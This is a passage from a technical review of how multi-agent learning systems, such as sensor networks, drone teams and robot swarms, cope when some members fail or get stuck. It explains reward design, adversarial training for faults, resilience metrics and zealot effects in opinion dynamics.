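where the V's are the two estimates and T, the temperature, sets how much the choice depends on chance. The temperature was 0.1, as Tumer reports in *A Scalable and Robust Multi-Agent Approach to Distributed Optimization*, a companion paper. A member that estimated "on" to be better by 0.1 therefore chose it 73% of the time, and one that estimated a lead of 0.3 chose it 95% of the time.

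Each run lasted 200 steps. All members acted at random for the first 20. At each step after that, three more began to learn, because a simultaneous start would have changed everyone's environment at once. In a group of 100, all members were learning by about step 54. Tumer drew 20 sets of distortions from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and averaged the results over 50 runs with each set.

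For comparison, Tumer ran a search with central control. At each step, it randomly changed a quarter of the on-off choices and kept the new selection if it beat the best so far.

When no members failed, those rewarded with the group score struggled to learn even in groups of 50, while both forms of the difference reward beat the central search. In groups of 1,000, the removal form did worse than the search. The comparison form's error was about 20 times smaller than the search's and more than 600 times smaller than that of members rewarded with the group score.

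In further runs, Tumer switched off between 10% and 50% of the members at step 100. The others kept learning with the same settings. They received no warning and, unlike some teams, had not trained with simulated failures.

| Group | Switched off | Paid the group score | Removal reward | Comparison reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 members | 10% | did not recover | recovered quickly | recovered quickly |
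| 100 members | 20% | did not recover | did not recover | recovered and beat the central search |
| 50 or 100 members | up to 50% | not reported | not reported | recovered and beat the central search |

In this comparison, half of a group of learners did better than a central search that had no failures and could use every device.

Suppose that 50 of 100 devices are on, their distortions sum to zero, and ten of them turn off. The distortions of the other 40 then typically sum to about 3 above or below zero, which makes the error about 0.07 by a rough calculation. The comparison reward changes at the next step. If the sum is now too high, members whose devices read too high get lower rewards for being on, regardless of which devices turned off.

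The comparison with the search shows less than it seems to, because the search was weak. In *Competition between adaptive agents*, Challet estimates the error of the best possible subset of N devices as about 4.6 × 2⁻ᴺ/√N for large N. For 25 devices, the number left when half of a group of 50 fails, this is about 0.00000003. The survivors could therefore still form almost perfect selections, so the experiment tested whether they could coordinate again, not whether enough of them remained. In a task that needs nearly every member, learning could not make up for losing half of them.

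The failed members were also silent, which is a mild fault. Tumer did not test members that misled the others, and the broadcast numbers stayed accurate. If a failed member could falsify the broadcast sum, every healthy member would calculate its reward from the false sum and learn to correct an error that did not exist.

*A Regret Minimization Approach to Multi-Agent Control* (2022) explains more generally why healthy learners need not identify the failed ones. It studies several learning controllers that act on one physical system. Each controller has a limit on its regret, meaning how much worse it performs than the best policy in hindsight, whatever the other controllers do. If one breaks, its output counts as a fixed part of the environment in the proof, and the limit still holds for the rest.

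This works because the controllers learn from the controls that the system actually applied. Some earlier methods calculate costs as if every controller had followed its policy, so those costs become wrong once a controller stops following it. However, the guarantee is only relative to the best that the working controllers could have done after the failure, which may still be poor.

### The Gur game and its reachable range

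That best result is easy to work out for a group that has to produce a particular number of "yes" votes. The Gur game is a method for reaching such a target with very simple members. Tung and Kleinrock (1996), in *Using finite state automata to produce self-optimization and self-control*, developed its basic theory. Zhong, Liang and Li (2025), in *Energy-Efficient and Robust QoS Control for Wireless Sensor Networks*, apply it to battery-powered sensors, only some of which need to report at any time.

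In each round, N members vote yes or no, and a referee who wants k yes votes counts them. If y is the fraction that voted yes, the referee announces the probability

$$P = 0.2 + 0.8\,e^{-20\,(y-k/N)^2},$$

which reaches 1 when the count is exactly right. Each member is then independently either rewarded, with probability P, or punished, and its own vote makes no difference.

Each member is a finite state automaton, a device with a short list of states and fixed rules for moving between them. Zhong and colleagues' example has six states in a row, three for "no" and three for "yes". A reward moves the member one state outward, or leaves it in place if it is already at the end of the row. A punishment moves it one state toward the middle, and a member already next to the middle crosses to the other side and changes its vote. Once the group reaches its target, punishments stop, so members stop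 changing their votes.

Now suppose that a members are stuck on yes and b are stuck on no. The healthy members can contribute any number of yes votes from 0 to N − a − b, so the total can be anything from a to N − b. A target k is therefore reachable only if

$$a \le k \le N-b .$$

With 100 members and a target of 40, the group can still reach its target with up to 40 members stuck on yes or up to 60 stuck on no. In a sensor network where "yes" means sending a report and "no" means sending nothing, a sensor with a dead battery is stuck on no. The network can lose 60 of its 100 sensors and still deliver 40 reports. The referee doesn't need a count of the working sensors, because it divides the number of reports by the original size of the network.

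If 30 members are stuck on yes, the group can still reach its target of 40 yes votes if 10 of the 70 healthy members vote yes and the other 60 vote no. If 50 are stuck on yes, the group will be at least 10 votes above its target, even if every healthy member votes no.

The automata don't always reach a reachable target. Zhong and colleagues start every member in the "no" state next to the middle. With 30 members stuck on yes, the first count is 30, P is 85.5%, and the referee punishes about 10 of the 70 healthy members. Those 10 switch to yes, and the group reaches its target after one round. This is luck, because the stuck members happened to bring the count close to 40 before anyone else moved.

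Failures in the middle of a game are harder to correct. Suppose the group has settled on 40 yes votes when 30 members become stuck on yes, 12 of whom were already voting yes. The count jumps to 58 and P falls to about 62%. In each round, the referee now punishes about 38% of the healthy members on each side. Since 42 of them vote no and 28 vote yes, more tend to switch from no to yes than from yes to no. The count therefore drifts away from the target and toward 65, where the healthy members are evenly split.

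This happens because each member's reward depends on the count but not on its own vote, so the member can't tell from the reward which way to move. Zhong and colleagues describe a related problem in automata with only two states, where the share of members voting yes fluctuates around one half whatever the target. Their extended game, which lets sensors sleep in turn, provably removes this drift and is 27% more energy-efficient than the original. Lost or duplicated messages can also make the referee miscount and pull a settled group off its target.

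A difference reward would supply the missing information about which way to vote. Suppose the group's score is minus the distance between the count and the target of 40. At a count of 58, a healthy member that votes yes gets a reward of −½ and one that votes no gets +½, so both learn to vote no. At a count of 40, any member that changed its vote would lower its reward. With 50 members stuck on yes, the healthy ones would all learn to vote no and hold the count at 50. In the Gur game, the referee would keep punishing 14.5% of members at that count, and some healthy ones would switch back to yes.

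### Offsetting the average but not the variation

A group of learners can meet a target on average but miss it in individual rounds. Challet analyses the minority game, in which members repeatedly choose between two sides and those on the less popular side win, so the group wastes least when it splits evenly. Learners that respond only to the overall result split evenly on average but may keep choosing at random. If they choose at random in a group of 100, the number on one side has a standard deviation of 5. If they react too strongly, they all switch sides together and the variation becomes far larger.

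If each learner subtracts its own choice from the result before responding to it, an even-sized group settles permanently into two halves, and the variation disappears. Challet notes that this subtraction is essentially the same idea as the comparison form of the difference reward.

Healthy members can therefore stop adding variation of their own, but they can't cancel variation that comes from random members. Suppose that 20 of 100 members fail and the target is 40 yes votes. If all 20 are stuck on yes, the healthy members learn to supply 20 yes votes, and the total is exactly 40 in every round. If the 20 vote at random, they supply 10 yes votes on average, with a standard deviation of about 2.2. The healthy members can supply the other 30, but because all members vote at the same time, they can't adjust when the random members supply 8 or 12 instead of 10. The total is exactly 40 in only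 18% of rounds.

The table shows how far the group misses its target of 40 on average once the healthy members have adapted as well as possible.

| Failed members | Stuck on yes | Stuck on no | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 1.8 |
| 30 | 0 | 0 | 2.2 |
| 50 | 10 | 0 | 2.8 |
| 70 | 30 | 10 | 3.3 |

Within the reachable range, a stuck member does less harm than a random one. The opposite holds in a vote, where four members stuck on the same option reduced the accuracy of the group of eleven much more than four random ones did. Healthy members who contribute to a total can adjust to any contribution that stays the same, whereas healthy voters could not respond to the stuck votes. Outside the range, stuck members do more harm than random ones because they leave the healthy members no room to adjust.

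The random column applies only if members fail independently. If 20 random members all followed the same coin flip, they would cast either 0 or 20 yes votes, and the group would miss its target by 10 in every round.

### Rewards that mistake failed members for working ones

In the device experiments, the members' rewards reflected the fact that failed members contributed nothing. In *Robust Utility Design in Distributed Resource Allocation Problems with Defective Agents*, Ferguson and Marden (2023) study the case where healthy members can't tell failed members from working ones. Their main example is a covering problem, such as placing sensors at locations of different value. A location counts in full if at least one working member covers it, and further members add nothing. "Stubborn" members occupy locations without covering them, and the healthy members count them as if they were working.

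A healthy member's reward for a location is the location's value times f(j), where j is the number of members that appear to be there. The difference reward sets f(1) = 1 and f(j) = 0 for any larger j, because only the first member adds value. Members then move until none can raise its reward by moving alone, a state called a Nash equilibrium.

Such a state can be much worse than the best one. Suppose member 1 can cover location X or Y, each worth 1, and member 2 can cover Y or a worthless location Z. If member 1 is at Y and member 2 is at Z, neither gains by moving alone, and the group gets 1 instead of 2. The price of anarchy is the lowest ratio, over all possible problems, of the group's value in such a state to its best possible value. For the difference reward it is one half, even without failures.

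Sharing some of the reward with later arrivals improves this. The best rule for large groups without failures is

$$f(j)=(j-1)!\;\frac{e-\sum_{i=0}^{j-1}\frac{1}{i!}}{e-1},$$

which guarantees 1 − 1/e, or 63.2%, of the best possible value. Ferguson and Marden also derive the rule that gives the best guarantee when up to m members are stubborn. For m = 2, their formulas give these values:

| | Difference reward | Best rule without failures | Best rule for two stubborn members |
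|---|---|---|---|
| f(1) | 1 | 1 | 0.836 |
| f(2) | 0 | 0.418 | 0.418 |
| f(3) | 0 | 0.254 | 0.254 |
| Guarantee without failures | 50% | 63.2% | 59.0% |
| Guarantee with two stubborn members | 0% | 25.4% | 30.4% |

The guarantees in the last row come from a simple case. One healthy member chooses between an empty location worth 1 and a location worth 3.9 where two stubborn members sit. Under the rule that is best when no members fail, the reward at the occupied location is 3.9 × 0.254 = 0.99, slightly less than the 1 at the empty one, so the member wrongly chooses the empty one. The robust rule cuts the reward for being alone to 0.836, and the member then chooses correctly. Under the difference reward, the member gets no reward at the occupied location however valuable it is, so the group can lose almost everything.

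A difference reward can therefore help a group recover from large failures or allow it to collapse, depending on whether the score it is based on counts failed members as contributing. With two stubborn members, the robust rule raises the guarantee by about a fifth, from 25.4% to 30.4%, but when no members fail, it lowers the guarantee by about 7%. These guarantees describe the worst case over all possible problems, and an ordinary group would usually do better under any of the three rules.

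Ferguson (2024), in *On the Role of Information in the Control of Multi-Agent Systems*, also considers members that each fail with a known probability p, so a location with x members has at least one working member with probability 1 − pˣ. At p = 0.75, that probability is 25% with one member and 44% with two. The second member adds almost as much as the first, so a good rule should encourage members to share locations. The best rule for this case guarantees 86% of the best expected value, compared with about 53% for the rule designed for reliable members. But if the members turn out to be reliable, it guarantees only 31%, about half of what the rule designed for reliable members would. A designer therefore needs a fairly good estimate of the failure rate before using such a rule.

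Members that only lose sight of the others do less damage. *The Cost of Denied Observation in Multiagent Submodular Optimization* (2020) considers a broader class of problems, in which each extra member adds less than the one before. When k members can't observe the others' choices, the guarantee for many reward rules is 1/(2 + k), or 17% when k is four. With difference rewards it is 1/(1 + k), or 20%, if the others can still see at least one of the k. Designers may not need a special rule for this fault. In numerical tests, *Optimal Utility Design with Arbitrary Information Networks* (2025) found that the best rule for full information stayed close to optimal even when some or all members couldn't see one another.

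Some randomness in the healthy members' choices can also protect a group from very bad outcomes. Suppose that a location worth 1,000 appears occupied but isn't covered, and that the difference reward is 0 for going there and 1 for staying at a location worth 1. A member that always takes the higher reward never finds the valuable location. A member that uses the same choice rule as Tumer's learners, with a temperature of 0.5, goes there 12% of the time, which raises the expected value from 1 to about 120. But when the rewards are accurate, the same randomness means that 12% of the time it chooses a worthless location over one worth 1. At Tumer's temperature of 0.1, the member would almost never make that mistake, but it would visit the valuable location only about once in 22,000 choices. *Randomization to Balance Performance under Nominal and Compromised Communication* (2026) studies how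 to set the temperature so that a group stays near its best when communication works and avoids arbitrarily poor results when it doesn't.

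## Training teams to expect failed members

Tumer's devices kept learning after half of them had failed, so the rest could find a new balance by trial and error. Many teams can't do this, often because their designers train them in simulation and then freeze what they have learned. If a drone in such a team loses its partner in a crash, it has to rely on the behaviour it already has.

Agents that train together learn one another's habits. If one pursuer always blocks the left exit, its partner learns to guard only the right one and never learns what to do when the left is open. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) measured this dependence by training pairs of agents from scratch several times in a small laser-tag game, then mixing the pairs. Agents that had trained together scored 30.44 on average, while mixed pairs scored 20.03, or 34% less, although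 all the agents had trained under identical conditions. The loss did not appear in two other games, presumably because they required no coordination.

A failed partner is a bigger change than an unfamiliar one. The three pursuers that Shi and colleagues trained without failures completed their task in 87.2% of tests. When the middle pursuer failed at the fifth step, the rate fell to 38.2%. In one chase, the two remaining pursuers closed in on the prey but hovered in a corner until it escaped. When a pursuer failed at the same step in teams that had trained with failures, they completed 78.9% of tests. Two pursuers were usually enough, so most of the loss seems to have come from not having learned to hunt as a pair.

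### Choosing the failures

The basic remedy is to make members fail during training while still rewarding the team for its results. The designer chooses which member fails, when, for how long and what it does instead of its job. A brief failure may teach the others to wait, while a permanent one teaches them to take over the lost member's work. A silent member leaves its work undone, and one that acts randomly can also obstruct the others.

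Shi and colleagues choose at random which team member fails and when. Experiences from before a failure resemble one another, but those from after it vary widely, so they train more often on the experiences that the current networks handle worst. Late in training, this method drew nearly 30% more post-failure experiences than uniform sampling would have. In a patrol task where the survivors have to chase the attacker that disabled their team-mate, the team learned no effective strategy without this method.

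Their networks also have to detect a failure. The method replaces a failed member's data with an extreme value. The part of the network that sets how much each input counts, called an attention module, learns when to ignore that value. In one task, the survivors had to retrieve resources from a failed member before resuming the chase. Their attention shifted to that member until they reached it, then returned to the prey.

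| Step at which a member fails | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| 5 | 78.9% |
| 10 | 77.0% |
| 15 | 79.8% |
| 20 | 80.8% |
| 25 | 84.6% |
| No failure | 84.1% |

Late failures do little harm, probably because many chases are nearly over by then.

Training with teams of different sizes may be enough to prepare a team for members that simply disappear. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-UAV Data Harvesting Under Variable Team Sizes*, Lamenza, Olivieri de Souza and Endler (2026) trained simulated drones to collect data from sensors on the ground. Each training run used teams of one to eight drones. A lost drone vanishes from the information the others receive, so a team of five that loses one faces much the same problem as a team that started with four.

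One experiment compared a drone team trained at varying sizes with one always trained with five drones. Neither team experienced failures during training. In testing, both started with five drones, and each drone could fail permanently at any step, except that the last remaining drone never failed. As the failure probability rose from 0 to 1, the fixed-size team's success rate dropped sharply, while the success rate of the team trained at varying sizes stayed high, even when four of the five drones vanished at the first step.

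Adding failures to training with varied team sizes brought no consistent benefit. Teams trained with failure probabilities of 0, 0.0005 and 0.002 per drone at each step took an average of 31.2, 36.2 and 32.9 seconds to finish a mission without failures. Lamenza and colleagues trained only one team for each condition, so these differences could be due to chance. The tests at those low failure rates were also probably too mild to reveal a benefit. The team trained without failures took 31.2 seconds whether or not drones failed during the test, even though team size made a large difference in another test, where one drone needed 119 seconds and eight needed 25.

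### MARTA

Random failures often strike when they hardly matter. MARTA, the method that Mguni and colleagues developed, learns to cause them at the worst moments. Two programs train alongside the team: a switcher, which chooses when a malfunction happens and to whom, and an adversary, which supplies the faulty action, either random or worst-case. At each step of training:

1. Every member proposes its normal action, and the adversary proposes a faulty one for each member.
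2. The switcher either does nothing or picks one member.
3. If it picks a member, that member's faulty action replaces its normal one. The others act as they intended.
4. The team receives a reward r. The switcher receives −r, minus a cost c if it caused a malfunction.
5. The members learn to raise the team's reward, and the switcher learns to lower it without spending too much.

Because of the penalty c, the switcher gains only from malfunctions that lower the team's expected future reward by more than c. Suppose that c is 2, and that a malfunction lowers this reward by 0.5 on an empty road and by 10 at a crossing. The switcher then gains only by acting at the crossing. In a traffic simulation, it concentrated its malfunctions at intersections and at the points where vehicles enter or leave. If c is close to zero, the switcher gains from malfunctions almost everywhere, and the team may learn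 to be so cautious that it performs badly.

The cost can be hard to set because it must be in the same units as the reward. A second version of MARTA instead gives the switcher a budget of n malfunctions. The switcher observes how many remain, so it can save some for later.

The convergence proof uses an equation for v(s), the team's expected future reward from situation s when everyone plays as well as possible:

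$$v(s)=\min\Bigl\{\,c+\min_{i,\,a_i}\max_{a_{-i}}Q(s,a),\;\; \max_{a}\Bigl[R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')\Bigr]\Bigr\}.$$

The first term is the value when member i, chosen to do the most damage, takes the worst action and the others respond as well as they can. Q is the value of a joint action, and c is the switcher's penalty for causing a malfunction. The second term is the value if nothing fails, which is the immediate reward R plus the value of the next situation s′, discounted by a factor γ below 1. The switcher causes a malfunction only when the first term is smaller.

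Mguni and colleagues prove that repeatedly applying the right-hand side brings any two starting estimates of v closer together, so they converge to a single solution. A learning version also converges if it stores a separate value for every situation and action. If it instead approximates the values with a weighted sum of fixed features, it still converges, and its error is at most 1/√(1 − γ²) times that of the best such approximation, or about seven times at γ = 0.99. The experiments used neural networks, which neither guarantee covers.

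MARTA was added to QMIX, a standard method that learns a value for each member's actions and combines these values into a team value. The tests covered traffic, foraging, a game of tag and battles in the video game StarCraft.

| Task | Members | Chance of a malfunction per step | QMIX alone | QMIX with MARTA | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 6 | 10% | −54.2 | −48.2 | 11.1% |
| Foraging | 4 | 20% | 0.65 | 0.94 | 44.6% |
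| Tag | 4 | 10% | 395 | 480 | 21.4% |
| StarCraft, three units | 3 | 20% | 1.14 | 2.45 | 114.9% |
| StarCraft, eight units | 8 | 20% | 4.18 | 4.57 | 9.3% |

The two StarCraft rows show how much team size matters. At most one member malfunctions at a time, so each member malfunctions on 6.7% of steps in the team of three and 2.5% in the team of eight. The larger team also has more members to cover for the one that malfunctions.

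These are averages over only three training runs. With another base method, VDN, MARTA raised the score in the three-unit battle by 116.7%, from 2.57 to 5.57, but the standard deviation of the lower score was 3.14. In the game of tag, a version with randomly timed malfunctions did much worse than the full method, which is better evidence that the switcher matters.

The malfunctions were also intermittent. In the traffic test, one member acted wrongly on about a tenth of steps. A team that can tolerate these lapses may still be unable to compensate for a member that fails permanently.

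### Random members and their messages

Pina, De Silva and Artaud (2024) tested longer failures in *Towards Self-Adaptive Resilient Swarms Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Six simulated lumberjacks had to cut trees, some of which needed several lumberjacks at once. In one version of the two-million-step training, a member acted at random from step 800,000 to step 1,000,000. The team trained this way earned more reward than a normally trained team when a member began acting at random in testing, and about the same when nobody failed.

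When two members began acting at random in testing, both the normally trained team and a team that had trained with two random members lost much of their reward, and the team trained with random members seemed to do even worse. Pina and colleagues suggest that two failures confused the learners. But the failures in training also lasted until step 1,500,000, which left the team half as long to relearn normal teamwork, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the number of failures from the effect of their duration.

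Messages might help the healthy members notice a failure, or they might spread its effects. In *Exploring Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Under Agent Malfunction* (2025), Pina and De Silva gave four lumberjacks a second network that turned each member's observations into a message of ten numbers for the others. One member began acting randomly at step 500,000 of training, and either recovered at step 800,000 or never did.

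When the failed member recovered, teams that exchanged messages returned to high rewards faster than teams that didn't. If the member stayed random, rewards stayed low with or without messages. Pina and De Silva think the failed member's messages, which looked very different from the others', misled the team.

The evidence for this is weak. During the failure, teams that exchanged messages still did slightly better than teams that didn't. The failed member's messages also came from the same network as everyone else's, so they may have looked different mainly because that member was usually somewhere else on the map. When the experimenters scrambled all the messages in a further test, the team still learned the task once the random member had recovered, so its members had probably relied more on their own observations than on messages.

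The task also limited what any team could achieve. Each tree needed between one and four lumberjacks at once. If all four requirements were equally common, a quarter of the trees needed the whole team, and the three healthy members could cut those only when the random one happened to be in the right place.

Messages are more clearly useful when the environment changes but every member still works. In *Collaboration Promotes Group Resilience in Multi-Agent RL*, Shraga, Azran and colleagues (2025) changed the environment, for example by blocking paths in a mine, and let members share their most surprising experiences. Groups that communicated kept more of their earlier performance than groups that didn't. A working miner that reports a new wall gives its team-mates accurate information, which a broken miner might not do.

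### Separating the drop from the recovery

A single average can hide whether a team barely noticed a failure or collapsed and then recovered. *Cooperative Resilience in Artificial Intelligence Multiagent Systems* (2024) therefore compares performance over time in a disrupted run with that in an undisrupted one. Suppose a failure happens at time t_d, performance is worst at t_f, and the run ends at t_r. Let F be the average ratio of disrupted to undisrupted performance between t_d and t_f, and R the same average between t_f and t_r. The score is then

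$$\rho=\frac{t_d+F\,(t_f-t_d)+R\,(t_r-t_f)}{t_r}.$$

*Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas* (2026) prints F and R as integrals, but an undisturbed run would score 1 only if they are averages. *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (2025) gives a score of 1 for matching the baseline.

For example, suppose a member fails at step 20 of 100 and performance is worst at step 30. A team that keeps 70% of its normal performance during the drop and 90% afterwards scores 0.90, and so does a team that keeps 35% during the drop and 95% afterwards. The first team would be the better choice for a task where a brief collapse is dangerous. The score also depends on when the failure happens. A team that works at half its normal level after a failure scores 0.6 if the failure comes at step 20 and 0.9 if it comes at step 80.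 F and R are therefore worth reporting separately, along with the time of the failure.

Ratios can also make a poor team look resilient. Shraga and colleagues define resilience as the share of performance that a group keeps, and point out that a group that does nothing would appear highly resilient. Similarly, when Pina and colleagues trained each lumberjack independently, without a combined team value, a random member caused no large drop in reward, but the team earned far less than the others even when all its members worked.

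Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) test robustness and resilience separately in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. For robustness, they measure the reward while a disturbance continues. For resilience, they remove the disturbance and start the team from the resulting situation. A team can pass one test and fail the other. For instance, it may cope with constant noise but be unable to continue from an unusual position. The second test doesn't apply if a member never recovers, because the others have to adapt while the fault is still there.

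### The price of preparation and its limits

Training a team for failures can somewhat reduce its performance when nothing fails. When no member failed, Shi and colleagues' fault-trained team completed 84.1% of tasks, compared with 87.2% for the ordinary team. If these figures are comparable, the training lowers the completion rate by 3.1 percentage points when nothing fails and raises it by 40.7 when a member fails at step 5, so it improves the average if such failures happen in more than about 7% of chases. The loss could be smaller, since their reward curves were similar for all methods when nothing failed.

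MARTA's results all come from runs with malfunctions, so they don't show how much performance a team trained this way loses when no agent malfunctions. In the traffic task, MARTA learned more slowly at first than QMIX alone, and its total reward over training was 42% worse, although it was ahead by the end.

Better training settings can sometimes improve both a team's normal performance and its ability to handle disturbances. In 82,620 experiments with robot hands, drones, traffic lights and power grids, Li and colleagues found that choosing the best settings for each task raised normal performance by 53%, robustness by 35% and resilience by 60% on average. Under mild disturbances, the teams that cooperated best also tended to be the most robust, but this link weakened as the disturbances grew.

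The larger risk is that a team learns to handle only the failures it has met. Li and colleagues found that robustness to faulty actions is a poor predictor of robustness to faulty observations, and that coping with small disturbances to every member is a poor predictor of coping with a large one to a single member. Shi and colleagues found similar evidence when they tested M3DDPG, which prepares each member for the worst actions its team-mates might take. It did worse than their own method in every scenario where a member stopped working.

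A learned adversary can widen the range of failures a team trains against, but only within the limits its designer sets. *Fault-Tolerant MARL for CAVs under Observation Perturbations for Highway On-Ramp Merging* (Shi, Pei and colleagues, 2025) describes training cars to merge while another program falsifies one car's observations. The program sets the size of the error, because random errors are mostly too small to matter. But the error can't exceed a fixed maximum, and the program can't make a car stop responding.

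MARTA matched EIR, an earlier robust method, when the same member malfunctioned at the same rate in training and testing, and outperformed it when any member could malfunction at any moment in testing. But MARTA performed worse when the test failures differed from those in training than when they matched.

The experiments with failed members cover only a few kinds of failure:

| Experiment | What the failed member does | How long it lasts |
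|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues, pursuers | stops moving, sensing and communicating | permanently |
| Lamenza and colleagues, drones | disappears, and the others know it | permanently |
| Mguni and colleagues, MARTA | acts at random or as harmfully as possible | on some steps |
| Pina and colleagues, six lumberjacks | acts at random | for part of training and half of the test episodes |
| Pina and De Silva, four lumberjacks | acts at random, in one test with all messages scrambled | for part of training or until its end |

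None of them includes a member that repeats one fixed action, although Mguni and colleagues mention stuck actuators as a fault they want teams to survive. A team trained with random members may learn to keep its distance from a failed one. That would be a poor response to a robot stuck in a doorway, because the others would have to move it or get around it.

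## Stuck members in groups that copy one another

Physicists and swarm engineers have studied stuck members closely, but mostly in groups without a vote counter. In these groups, each member repeatedly hears others' opinions and revises its own until most of the group agrees. Honeybees choose a new nest this way, and robots can use the same process to choose between two sites. A stuck member, called a zealot in the literature, broadcasts its opinion like the others but never revises it.

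### Three rules for copying

Under the voter model, a member picks another member at random and adopts its opinion. Under the local majority rule, it samples several others and adopts the opinion that most of them hold. Under cross-inhibition, a member that hears a conflicting opinion drops its own and becomes undecided, and only undecided members adopt what they hear.

Suppose 60 of 100 members favour A, 40 favour B, and nobody is stuck. In one round of the voter model, about 40% of the 60 A supporters hear B and switch, and about 60% of the 40 B supporters hear A and switch. About 24 members switch in each direction, so on average A's lead stays the same. Under cross-inhibition, the same 24 on each side become undecided instead, but they then hear A more often than B, so A's lead grows. Under the local majority rule, a member that samples seven others finds a majority for A 71% of the time,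 so A's share rises from 60% toward 71%.

None of these rules favours the better option, so engineers often make members broadcast their option for longer, or more often, when they judge it to be good. The voter model with this addition is called the weighted voter model.

### Why a stuck member has more influence here

A stuck member has more influence in a group whose members repeatedly copy one another than in a single vote, where it casts only one ballot. The others hear its opinion in every round, and those who adopt it pass it on, while the stuck member never changes its own.

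Mobilia, Petersen and Redner (2007), in *On the Role of Zealotry in the Voter Model*, worked out the effect on the average opinion. Let a be the share of the whole group that supports A, and let z_A and z_B be the shares stuck on A and on B. If each member revises its opinion once per round on average, their equation for a large group becomes

$$\frac{da}{dt}=z_A-(z_A+z_B)\,a,$$

with the solution

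$$a(t)=a^*+\bigl(a(0)-a^*\bigr)e^{-(z_A+z_B)t},\qquad a^*=\frac{z_A}{z_A+z_B}.$$

The healthy members' influences on one another cancel out, as in the example with 60 and 40, so only the stuck members move the average.

For example, suppose a group of 100 has two members stuck on A and six stuck on B, and all 92 healthy members start with A. If the group voted once, A would win 94 to 6. With repeated copying, support for A falls to 56% after ten rounds, drops below half after about 13, and is 26% after 50. It settles at 2/(2 + 6), or 25%. The healthy members' original opinions affect only how long this takes. Adding healthy members slows the decline but doesn't change the final level.

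If every stuck member supports B, average support for A falls to zero. A single stuck member among 100 halves that support about every 69 rounds. Kitching, Ramirez and colleagues (2025) note in *Breaking co-existence* that one zealot, or stuck member, eventually brings any finite voter-model group to its opinion.

When equal numbers are stuck on each side, the group splits evenly on average but may move far from an even split. Mobilia and colleagues show that the size of these swings depends on the number of stuck members, not their share of the group. With one on each side, every split is equally likely. With eight on each side, support for A has a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points, whether the group has a thousand members or a million. The review *Opinion dynamics* (2025) describes the same pattern in several versions of the model, with the group swinging between two large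 majorities when few members are stuck and staying near one fixed split when many are.

The other rules resist stuck members better. The table shows the share of a very large group that still supports A in the long run if every healthy member starts with A and all the stuck members support B. The figures come from the average equation for each rule. The two options are equally good except in the weighted column.

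| Stuck on B | Voter model | Weighted voter model, B 90% as good as A | Cross-inhibition | Local majority, samples of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% | 90% | 98% | 99% |
| 5% | 0% | 50% | 89% | 95% |
| 10% | 0% | 0% | 76% | 90% |
| 15% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 84% |
| 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the weighted voter model, support for A declines steadily as more members get stuck, because each stuck member keeps an average of nine healthy ones on B. If B were only half as good as A, each would keep just one. Under cross-inhibition, support for A holds up well until about 13% of members are stuck, then collapses. Under the local majority rule, the collapse comes at about 20%. The outcome under these two rules also depends on A's initial support. With 10% of members stuck on B, a group that samples seven at a time keeps A only if A begins with more than about 55% support.

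Kitching and colleagues also vary how influence grows with numbers. In many groups, four people are less than four times as persuasive as one. If they are only twice as persuasive, small minorities have disproportionate influence, and stuck members can't eliminate the other opinion. With 10% stuck on B, about 41% of such a group would go on supporting A. The same effect prevents the healthy members from reaching agreement.

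### Robots that never change their minds

In *Cross-inhibition leads to group consensus despite the presence of strongly opinionated minorities*, Reina, Zakir and colleagues (2022) tested two of the rules on 100 Kilobots, small robots that move on vibrating legs and exchange infrared messages over about 10 centimetres. The robots moved around a square metre of floor and updated their opinions every 30 seconds for an hour. Each swarm started evenly split between two equally good options, and its stuck robots were also evenly split.

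| Rule | Stuck robots | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Voter model | 4 | Undecided most of the time, with brief and unstable agreement |
| Voter model | 20 | No agreement |
| Cross-inhibition | 20 | Quick agreement that lasted the full hour |
| Cross-inhibition | 30 | Large majorities, but the swarm changed sides more than once |

Reina and colleagues also give a formula for cross-inhibition in a very large swarm. If a share z of the swarm is stuck on each side, the healthy robots that support A and B settle at

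$$\frac{1-3z\pm\sqrt{5z^2-6z+1}}{2}$$

of the whole swarm, with the plus sign for whichever option is ahead. For 20 stuck robots in 100, z is 0.1. About 69 of the 80 healthy robots then support one option, one or two support the other, and ten are undecided. The two solutions merge when z reaches 0.2, so the swarm can hold a majority until stuck robots make up 40% of it.

The run with 30 stuck robots was below that limit but still unstable. The formula predicts about 51 healthy robots on one side and four on the other, but it doesn't include chance, which can switch the majority from one side to the other in a swarm with only 70 healthy robots. Reina and colleagues ran each of the four conditions once, so the table is more an illustration of the theory than a measure of how often each outcome occurs. Neither option was wrong, so the experiments tested only whether a swarm could agree.

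Robots that choose at random do less damage than robots stuck on the wrong option. Robohub's *Robust distributed decision-making in robot swarms* (2017) describes an experiment in which 400 Kilobots chose between option A (quality 9) and option B (quality 7). On average, 10% of the robots malfunctioned by adopting a random opinion whenever they should have updated. The experimenters compared the weighted voter model with a "three-valued" rule that works much like cross-inhibition. Under this rule, a robot's belief is 1 for A, 0 for B or ½ for undecided, and a robot that meets a contradictory belief moves to ½.

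With the three-valued rule, all the working robots were signalling for A after just over four minutes. The weighted voter model settled faster, but with fewer than 90% signalling for A on average. Reina and colleagues' equations give a similar gap if we treat the random robots as stuck, with 5% on each option. Under the weighted voter model, 85% of the healthy robots support A, compared with 96% under cross-inhibition, where nearly all the others are undecided. If the faulty 10% had all been stuck on B, only 61% of the healthy robots would have supported A under the weighted voter model.

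### Well-connected members and mixed groups

In the groups described so far, any member could hear any other, but in a network some members have a much larger audience. In *On the role of zealots in a best-of-n problem on a heterogeneous network*, Njougouo, Tuci and colleagues (2024) simulated a network of 1,000 members, most with few connections and some with many. Option B was 90% as good as A, the members started evenly split, and every zealot supported B.

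When the zealots had eight connections each, the fewest in the network, 150 of them converted every healthy voter-model member to B. Under a local majority rule in which members considered all their neighbours, the same 150 zealots made no difference. In the table above, the weighted voter model's limit is 10%, or 100 members. Here it took at least 128 zealots, probably because they had about half the average number of connections.

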